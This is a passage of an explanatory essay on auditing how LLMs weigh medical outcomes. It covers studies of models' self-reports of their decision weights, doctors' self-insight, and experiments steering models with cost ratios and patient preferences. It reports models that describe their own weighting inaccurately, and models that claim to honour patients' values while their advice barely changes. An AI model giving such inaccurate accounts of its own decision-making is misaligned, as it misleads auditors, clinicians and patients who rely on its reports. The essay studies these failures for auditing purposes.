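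Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing the weights themselves. For example, they could train three versions of an LLM to weigh strokes against bleeds differently, then ask each version for its weighting.

| Bleeds per stroke, trained in | Recovered from its choices | Reported when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 3 |

The LLM reports 3 in all three versions regardless of how it acts, so someone who tested only the middle version would wrongly conclude that it describes itself very accurately.

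In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, though on everyday choices such as flats, loans and holidays. They invented 100 decision makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. Each choice involved five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They trained the models on 50 choices by each decision maker, without showing the models the weights.

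Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model could not guess his preferences from common sense. The researchers had the models choose between new pairs and used those choices to estimate the weights they were now using, which closely matched the intended ones. They asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute in separate conversations, so that the models could not infer the answer from their own choices.

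The table gives the correlation between the weights a model reported and the weights it used. A correlation of 1 means the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

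The researchers then trained each model further on the correct weights for half of the decision makers and tested it on the other half. They also tested 100 new decision makers whose weights had not been trained into the models, so the models had to rely on their existing preferences. Training on accurate reports improved these answers too, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is the most encouraging result for medicine, where a model's weights mostly come from ordinary training and nobody has a list of the correct answers.

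A high correlation is still not enough for an auditor, who needs to know how much one outcome counts relative to another. Suppose a model acts on weights of 60 for strokes, 20 for bleeds and 10 for daily pills, but its stated weights are 70, 50 and 45. The stated weights are exactly half the true ones plus 40, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet a stroke counts as much as three bleeds under the true weights and only 1.4 under the stated ones. For the stroke drug, the stated weights imply a treatment threshold of 2.4%, when the real one is 1.1%.

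### Following weights without being able to report them

A model can learn to act on a set of weights well before it can describe them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and tested the largest version during training, which included no examples of self-report. After 1,000 steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated with those it was using at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

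The smaller versions learned to make the right choices about as well, with a correlation of about 0.9, but did not learn to describe them. In two of them, the weights they reported ended up negatively correlated with the weights they acted on, so on average they chose against the attributes they reported favouring. Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why. A hospital could therefore have software that follows its weighting closely but describes it wrongly, and the hospital could not detect this from the quality of the advice.

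Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of accurate self-report inside the models. In models that reported accurately, the parts that mattered most for making a choice overlapped more with the parts that mattered for describing it. The overlap averaged 0.34 in accurate models and 0.08 in inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical use of the parts. Scores in the two groups were too similar to classify a single model reliably, and the test requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial chatbots rarely have. The test may eventually help assess self-reports that nobody can check against behaviour.

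Critics doubt that accurate reports show a model observing its own decisions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model trained on Macbeth's choices may have just stored the fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible. Singh and colleagues also tested other claims of introspection and found that four open-weight models often could not distinguish changes to their internal activity from unusual prompts.

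A model may report its weighting correctly because it has stored the weighting as a fact, and a stored fact can go out of date. Suppose a model has stored that it counts a stroke as being as bad as three bleeds. If a hospital then adds an instruction that makes it count a stroke as five, the model might still report three. Since weightings can change with the task and the wording of the prompt, auditors should ask the model for its weighting in the same setting in which it gives advice, and check whether the two change together.

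Another difficulty is that training models to report on themselves may work only for the models included in the training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training add-ons that get fine-tuned models to describe the behaviour they have learned. *WaXup* (2026) reports that such training quickly led to memorisation of the practice models, after which performance on unfamiliar models stopped improving. Adding blends of the practice models raised the rate at which unfamiliar models disclosed their trained behaviour by 4.7 percentage points. A developer who wants credit for accurate self-reports should therefore test them on models and medical decisions that were left out of the training.

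### Doctors also misjudge their own weights

Doctors, the natural comparison, are not very reliable at describing how they make decisions either. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues asked 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England, to rate 130 imaginary patients for treatment with cholesterol-lowering drugs. The patients differed in 13 ways, including cholesterol level and other risk factors for heart disease. The researchers could then compare the factors that affected each doctor's decisions with the policy the doctor described.

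*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) found that doctors tended to overrate the importance of certain factors. Harries rejected the explanations that the doctors knew their own policies but could not put them into words, and that the mismatch came from the statistical method. The doctors' stated policies resembled the information they chose to look at more than the information that affected their decisions. The VALUEPRISM explanations raise a similar problem, because a model may discuss a principle without giving it much weight.

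A later study, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, asked 32 family doctors to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one researchers had fitted to their prescribing. A doctor's stated policy is therefore not obviously a more accurate description of their prescribing than the fitted one.

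Chandak and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hermann and colleagues as further evidence that doctors' stated priorities diverge from their decisions, but the study supports a slightly different point. According to *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making*, it concerned how doctors judge whether a patient is capable of making a decision, for example when the patient refuses life-saving chemotherapy and wants assisted suicide. About 26% of the doctors said their own values influenced such judgements rather much or very much, and 22% said their values had no influence. This suggests that values enter a judgement that is supposed to be about the patient's abilities. But the percentages are self-reports, so they can't show how far the doctors' accounts were from their behaviour.

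People can do slightly better in some settings. Plunkett and colleagues give 0.80 as the highest correlation any study has found between the weights people report and the weights they use. The trained models reached 0.74 and 0.75, but the comparison is rough because the people and the models faced different choices.

Doctors' limited self-knowledge is a poor reason to accept a model's account of its own weights unchecked. A doctor who misdescribes their weighting affects their own patients, while a popular chatbot that does so could mislead millions of people. A chatbot is also much easier than a doctor to test on a large number of cases.

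### What an auditor can do with a model's own account

An auditor who has only the model's account of its weights should record it as a claim, not a measurement. A "Values In the Model" label could accurately include a line such as "reports that one stroke counts as three bleeds" if the label also made clear that nobody had tested the claim.

An auditor who can put even a few cases to the model can easily test a precise claim. Suppose a model states that it counts a stroke as three bleeds, and it accepts the invented drug's stated effects. If it still advises a patient at 2% yearly risk against treatment, the claim is wrong. Advice to take the drug would support the claim only weakly, because any weight above 1.67 would lead to the same advice.

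A self-report can also help an auditor decide what to test. If the self-report includes the price of the drug, the auditor can repeat the case with a free prescription. Price may still have had an effect even if the self-report omits it.

A developer would need stronger evidence to justify relying on the reports themselves. One good test would be to train several versions of a medical model to choose between invented drugs, each using its own random weights for strokes, bleeds and other outcomes. Each version would then report its weights in a separate conversation. The differences between the reports should match the differences between the trained weights, and the exchange rates the reports imply should predict each version's advice on new drugs about as well as weights fitted to its choices do.

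The developer would also have to show that the original model's reports predict its own advice, because a model that accurately reports newly trained weights may not accurately report older ones. Suppose the original model reported that a stroke counts as much as three bleeds. If its choices gave a plausible range of 2.5 to 3.6 bleeds, an auditor would have some reason to trust its report on a related trade-off that nobody had tested. If its choices gave a range of 1.2 to 1.6, the auditor should use the choices and ignore the report.

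## Do AI systems follow weights they are given?

A hospital that can't rely on a model's description of its own weights could state the weights it wants in the prompt. Researchers call this steering, which means changing a model's weighting through instructions instead of retraining. A hospital might tell a model that a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or a patient might say that they care more about avoiding side effects than about living as long as possible. In three experiments with instructions like these, models usually reacted, but often by the wrong amount and sometimes in the wrong direction.

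### Telling a model how bad each error is

Liu and colleagues used the records of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes within five years. They turned each record into a short description with the woman's age, number of pregnancies, blood glucose and five other measurements, then prompted models to classify her risk of diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

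One extra sentence in the prompt gave the weight of a missed case relative to a false alarm. The 11 ratios ranged from a missed case being 20 times as bad as a false alarm to the reverse. The formula for the decision threshold shows what a model should do with some of them.

| Cost of a missed case : cost of a false alarm | Answer HIGH if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 20 : 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 : 1 | 33% |
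| 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 1 : 2 | 67% |
| 1 : 20 | 95% |

A model that followed these instructions would flag most of the women at 20 to 1 and very few at 1 to 20. In the two larger models, the operating points for instructions that weighted missed cases more heavily formed a separate group from those that weighted false alarms more heavily, but the two groups were close together. In the two smaller models, the groups were not separate.

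A model's one-word answer can stay the same while its probabilities shift slightly, so Liu and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model gave to each word. In their "mirror test", they raised the weight on a missed case from 2 to 20 times the weight on a false alarm, which should push a model towards HIGH. They then did the reverse, which should push it towards LOW. A model passed if its probabilities moved in the right direction for most patients both times.

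The test needs both halves because a model might react to the number 20 in the same way whichever error it applies to. Raising the number from 2 to 20 increased Qwen-2.5-7B's odds of answering HIGH by about 31%, whether the number applied to missed cases or to false alarms. A tester who had tried only missed cases would have concluded that the model was following its instructions.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with two paraphrases of the cost sentence. In one, a missed patient was "20 times as costly" as a wrongly flagged one. In the other, a missed diagnosis was "20-fold more serious" than an unnecessary alert. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of patients who moved in the right direction when missed cases carried more weight, and the second is the share when false alarms did.

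| Model | Original wording | "Times as costly" | "Fold more serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.9% / 79% | 62% / 49% | 20% / 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94% / 86% | 74% / 22% | 0.3% / 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% / 6% | 94% / 15% | 78% / 18% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% / 11% | 79% / 41% | 8% / 96% |

Only two of the 12 combinations passed, both of them larger models with the original wording. One of those models, Qwen-2.5-32B, also produced the worst failure. When the prompt called a missed diagnosis 20-fold instead of 2-fold more serious, the model shifted towards answering LOW for nearly every patient, so a hospital that raised the number to catch more cases would have caught fewer. The odds of a HIGH answer fell by about three quarters on average, enough to lower a woman's chance of a HIGH answer from 80% to 48%.

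The count depends partly on the numbers compared. When Liu and colleagues compared 10 with 2, Llama-3.1-70B's average responses had the right signs under all three wordings, which raises the count from two to four of 12. One of those was marginal, since the response moved in the right direction for only 51% of patients when false alarms were given more weight.

The mirror test uses two points on each side, so a model could pass it and still respond erratically between them. Liu and colleagues therefore added a "coherence test", which checks whether each patient's probability of a HIGH answer tends to rise or fall as it should across all five ratios on each side. The same two combinations did well, with Llama-3.1-70B showing the right trend on both sides for 78% of patients and Qwen-2.5-32B for 85%. In nine of the other ten combinations, the share was between 0.1% and 38%.

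Both tests are lenient because they check only the direction and order of a model's responses, not their size. A model could pass by raising a woman's chance of a HIGH answer from 90% to 91%, without changing its advice to anyone.

### Did the models register the costs at all?

A model might fail these tests because it never encoded the weights it was given, or because it encoded them but did not use them properly. To find out which, Liu and colleagues examined the long lists of numbers that an LLM's successive layers produce as they process a prompt. They averaged these numbers over prompts that gave more weight to missed cases, and separately over prompts that gave more weight to false alarms. They then checked which average the numbers for a new patient were closer to, a kind of test called a probe. They built a second probe the same way to distinguish women who developed diabetes from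 women who did not.

The models held information about both risk and costs. The best probe for each model ranked a woman who developed diabetes above one who did not 81% to 83% of the time, about as well as conventional prediction software. The cost probe was right every time in the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, but that means little on its own, because the two kinds of prompt contain different sentences and the early layers mostly store the text. A probe could still read the direction of the costs in the layers where the model's answer was forming, which is more informative.

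The models mostly failed to connect the size of a weight with the error it applied to. In Llama-3.1-70B, raising the weight from 2 to 20 changed the internal numbers in much the same way whichever error had the larger weight, and the shared part made up 68% to 94% of the change. This fits the behaviour in the mirror test, but it is only a correlation. To show that it causes the wrong answers, someone would have to alter the internal numbers and see whether the answers change.

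If the finding holds up, clearer instructions may not help much, because the models already register the content of the instructions. Combining the risk with the costs outside the model would be more promising.

### The default when nobody states a cost

Liu and colleagues also ran the prompt without any costs, to find each model's default operating point.

| Model | Share of women with diabetes flagged | Share of women without diabetes flagged |
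|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% |

All four models flagged more than half of the women who stayed free of diabetes. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop diabetes. At these rates, Qwen-2.5-7B would find five more cases than Llama-3.1-70B and raise 171 more false alarms, or about 34 for each extra case. A clinic that considers a missed case as bad as ten false alarms should prefer the Llama default, but Qwen would look better if the models were compared only on how many cases they catch.

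Telling the models that the two errors were equally bad moved all four towards LOW. This suggests they treated a missed case as the worse error by default, which is sensible in medicine. But these models also reacted to how such instructions were worded, so some of the shift may have come from the wording rather than the weighting.

These results are a poor guide to today's chatbots. All four models date from 2024, the smaller ones are very small by current standards, and the prompt made them answer in one word without any written reasoning. A model that could first write out that a ratio of 20 to 1 implies a threshold of 4.8% might do much better.

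### Steering more capable models

Yamin and colleagues tested more capable models on the four diagnostic tasks they had used to infer weights from choices. This time the prompt stated how much weight to give a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral. They then fitted weights to the models' decisions and compared them with the weights in the prompt.

They measured progress in ratios. Suppose a model by default acts as if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt sets the ratio at 8. Moving to 4 counts as going halfway, because 4 is twice 2 and half of 8. They counted a result as on target if the model went between 80% and 120% of the way, which in this example means a final ratio between about 6.1 and 10.6. If the model had to choose between the two diagnoses, its threshold would then be between 8.6% and 14%, whereas the prompt implied 11%. Even a result on target can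 therefore change the advice for patients near the threshold.

The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but how far they moved varied a great deal between models.

| Model | Moved in the wrong direction | What set it apart from the other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 12.5% of settings | Most often on target |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 25% of settings | Most often moved too little |
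| DeepSeek R1 | More often than any other model | Most often moved in the wrong direction |
| Llama 4 Scout | Less often than DeepSeek R1 | Most often moved too far |

More reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5, since its error rate with high reasoning was half its rate with minimal reasoning. But DeepSeek R1 also reasons before it answers and did worst, so reasoning alone does not solve the problem. OpenAI has released several versions since GPT-5, and these may follow the weights they are given more closely.

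Models shifted in the wrong direction more often on the ratio of missed cases to false alarms than on the cost of deferral. One likely reason is that, without instructions, they often deferred as if that cost were almost zero, so nearly any change was in the right direction. The ratio could move either way, so it is the fairer test of whether a model follows instructions.

Even after steering, a model's decisions did not all fit one set of costs. The costs fitted to the steered decisions explained 74% to 77% of them, depending on the model. They explained 85% of the decisions about heart disease and 67% of those about fever in children. An auditor who measured the costs a model had adopted would still fail to predict about one decision in four.

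### How much does steering improve decisions?

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the benefit of steering. They took a model's reported probabilities as fixed, replaced its default costs with those in the prompt, and calculated how much the total cost of its decisions should fall. The correlation between the predicted and actual falls was 0.56, so models whose default costs were further from those in the prompt tended to gain more, as expected, but the predictions were often well off.

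When Yamin and colleagues repeated the calculation with the costs the model had actually adopted, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.91. They conclude that most of the shortfall came from models adopting the stated costs imperfectly, and that their method describes steered decisions well. This is reasonable, but 0.91 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts, because the adopted costs came from the same decisions whose results they were then used to predict. The prediction behind the 0.56 did not use those decisions.

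The lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital, because the hospital knows only the weights it wrote in the prompt. To find out what effect the instruction had, the hospital would have to measure the model's weighting again after adding it.

A hospital would also have to measure its chatbot's weighting again after changing anything else in the prompt. Adding just a probability of illness made the models act as if deferral were worse, so a hospital that connected a better risk calculator to its chatbot could change the weighting by accident. None of the published results come from prompts that supplied both a probability and the weights, though a careful hospital would probably supply both.

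### Telling a model what the patient wants

Patients rarely express preferences as cost ratios. Basu tested whether models respond to ordinary statements of preference, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." Basu used 12 statements, two opposing ones for each of six topics: risk, quality versus length of life, cost, natural remedies, the burden of treatment, and how much patients want to decide for themselves. A thirteenth condition stated no preference.

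Basu added each statement to two cases based on the notes of American Medicaid patients. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. For each combination, four models made a recommendation, rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5, and reported whether they had acknowledged the patient's values.

| Model | Default aggressiveness | Average shift, in points | Moved in the expected direction |
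|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 statements |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

Every model reported acknowledging the patient's values every time, yet the models' advice shifted by averages of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. That is 13% to 27% of the maximum. The paper's text gives 3% to 7%, apparently because it divides by four twice.

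Basu regards it as a form of misalignment that the models fully acknowledged patients' values but shifted their advice only slightly. The acknowledgements are weak evidence that a model used a patient's values, since the prompt told the models to consider stated preferences and then asked whether they had. DeepSeek-R1, whose advice shifted the most, was the only model that ever reported that a patient's values had not influenced its recommendation.

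It is less clear that the shifts were too small. Four of the 12 statements gave no reason to change how aggressive the treatment should be. For example, a patient who asks to hear all the options wants more information, not necessarily more or less treatment. Basu left these four out of the count of expected directions but included them in the average shift, which lowers the average. Statements about risk moved the advice by about 1.2 points, and those about quality of life moved it by about 1.1.

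The models' advice could also shift less than the scale suggests, because a model that starts at 2 can fall by at most one point. If a model already recommends the safest option by default, its advice should stay the same when a patient asks for the safest option, but the count of expected directions treats this as a failure. This may partly explain Gemini 3 Pro's low score.

A vague preference such as "I prefer the safest option" doesn't specify how much benefit the patient would give up, so a tester can check whether the AI's advice shifts in the right direction but not whether it shifts by the right amount. If the patient had said they would accept one major bleed to avoid one stroke, but not two bleeds, the tester could have calculated what the advice should be.

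The study also has more basic limits. Each model rated the aggressiveness of its own advice, so it could change the score without changing the treatment, or change the treatment without changing the score. Each model also answered each combination only once. The study used only two cases, so the differences between models could easily change in a larger study. Basu plans to run one with 20 to 30 cases and clinicians as judges.

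### Can a better prompt help?

Basu then tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. With the original prompt, the advice moved by an average of 0.67 points, and it moved in the expected direction for four of the eight statements.

| Change to the prompt | Average shift, in points | More statements moved as expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Score each treatment on several criteria | 0.92 | Yes, 5 of 8 |
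| Report the model's default values first | 0.92 | Yes, 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change if the patient had the opposite values | 0.92 | No |
| Give examples of how values should change advice | 0.92 | No |
| Have a second prompt check the advice against the patient's values | 0.67 | No |
| List the patient's values before advising | 0.58 | No |

None of the six changes had a statistically significant effect. The best two made one more statement out of eight work as expected. Listing the patient's values first, which is probably what most people would try, slightly reduced the average shift. The second check could not have helped, because nobody passed its criticisms back to the model. It is still a reasonable idea, but this experiment did not test it.

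A result from outside medicine is also discouraging. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) put a model's own stated values into its instructions and then had it choose between options in dilemmas about AI risk. This did not reliably bring its choices closer to those values.

Basu suggests that developers may need to change the training instead. The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues suggests that this can work, since GPT-4o learned to follow the weights they had chosen. But the weights were for things like flats and holidays, so it is uncertain how well the method would work with a patient's notes.

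Training suits a weighting that a hospital wants to apply to all its patients. It is much less practical for individual patients' weightings, because each would need its own example choices and a new round of training. An auditor would still have to infer the weighting from the model's choices, because nobody can read it directly from a trained model.

### Letting the model estimate and a table decide

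A hospital could avoid most of these problems by using the model only to estimate how likely each outcome is. Ordinary software would then combine those estimates with a published table of weights, as in multi-criteria decision analysis. For the invented stroke drug, the record for one patient might look like this.

| Item | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly stroke risk without the drug | Model, from the patient's notes | 2% |
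| Share of strokes prevented | Trial | 60% |
| Added yearly risk of a major bleed | Trial | 2 points |
| Major bleeds that count as much as one stroke | Published table | 3 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 such patients | Formula: 12 × 3 − 20 | 16 bleeds avoided |
| Recommendation | Formula | Treat |

If a patient considers a stroke and a bleed equally bad, the software changes the weight on strokes from 3 to 1. The net benefit becomes 12 − 20 = −8, and the recommendation changes. This would not depend on how a model responds to a reworded prompt. The software would pass the mirror test every time, because a higher weight on strokes can only lower the treatment threshold.

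An auditor could also separate complaints about facts from complaints about values. If a doctor thinks the patient's risk is 1%, the hospital can check the model's estimates against what happens to patients. A doctor who thinks a stroke is only as bad as one bleed disagrees with a value judgment, and can use the published table to find out whom to raise it with.

The experiments offer some support for this division of work. In the Johns Hopkins study, the models contained information about risk as good as conventional software's, and failed mainly at combining it with the costs. But Liu and colleagues extracted that information with a probe, and a model's written estimate could be worse. Their measure also assesses only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so a model that doubled every patient's estimated risk would get the same score.

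In this design, doubled risk estimates would badly distort the weighting. With w = 3, the software should recommend the drug above a yearly stroke risk of 1.1%. If the model reported twice the true risk, patients would get the drug above a true risk of 0.56%, as if one stroke counted as six bleeds instead of the three the hospital had published. The hospital could discover this by following up patients. A group of 10,000 with an estimated risk of 2% should have about 200 strokes in a year without treatment, but would have only about 100.

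Random error is a problem too. It may be smaller for rare outcomes than the roughly 10 percentage points that Yamin and colleagues found, but even a one-point error would be too large for a threshold of 1.1%. For strokes, it would be safer to use an established risk calculator and have the LLM find the patient's age, blood pressure and medical history in the notes. An LLM's own estimates would be more useful for decisions with higher thresholds, or where no calculator exists.

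The model should also make its estimates without seeing the weights. Yamin and colleagues found that mentioning costs could change the probabilities a model reported. Llama 4 Scout's estimates typically differed by 22 points when costs were mentioned, compared with 10 points when the ordinary question was repeated. For DeepSeek R1, the differences were 16 and 9 points, and for GPT-5, mentioning costs increased the difference only slightly. A model that raised its estimates because missed cases are harmful would count that harm twice, which separate estimates are meant to prevent.

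### What the design loses

A table covers only the outcomes someone put in it. A violinist might refuse a drug that causes a slight tremor, and a patient who lives alone might worry more about a bleed than someone with family nearby. Software with rows only for strokes and bleeds leaves these concerns out, while an LLM can at least respond to them in conversation, even if it doesn't weigh them reliably.

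The design also needs a fixed list of options, which many medical questions don't have. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a headache hasn't given it a list of treatments to compare. The number of estimates also grows quickly. Comparing five treatments on six outcomes takes 30 probabilities, each with its own error. The approach therefore works better for common, well-studied decisions, such as whether to take a blood thinner or have a screening test, than for open-ended advice.

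One compromise is to let the model or a doctor depart from the table's recommendation if they record the reason. The violinist's doctor would write "tremor would end the patient's career" and advise against the drug. An auditor could read all the departures if they were rare. If they made up a third of cases, the published weights would no longer describe the hospital's advice, but the hospital could use the recorded reasons to decide which rows to add to the table.

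The hospital would also have to check how the model presents the recommendation. If the table favours the drug but the model writes one sentence about strokes and three paragraphs about bleeding, many patients will decline the drug. An auditor should therefore check the message patients receive as well as the calculation behind it.

### Weights that remain hidden

Publishing the table does not reveal every value judgement, because some are made in choosing and defining its rows. A single row for "stroke", as in the ticagrelor review, gives disabling and minor strokes the same weight. If the drug mainly prevents minor strokes, that weight may make it look much better than it is. The hospital can fix this by giving each kind of stroke its own row, but the model must then estimate the risk of each.

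The period the table covers can matter even more. Suppose a screening test prevents one cancer death per 1,000 people after ten years and causes 50 false alarms in the first year. A table that covers only the first year includes the false alarms but not the prevented death, so the software will reject the test however heavily the hospital weights a cancer death.

Whoever chooses the options also influences the result. If the software compares a blood thinner only with no treatment, it can't recommend a safer drug. If "see a doctor first" is not an option, the software can't defer to a doctor. If it is an option with no penalty, the software may defer too often, as the models in Yamin and colleagues' study did. The table needs a weight for the delay and expense of another appointment, and patients who live two hours from a clinic may want a different weight from patients who live next door.
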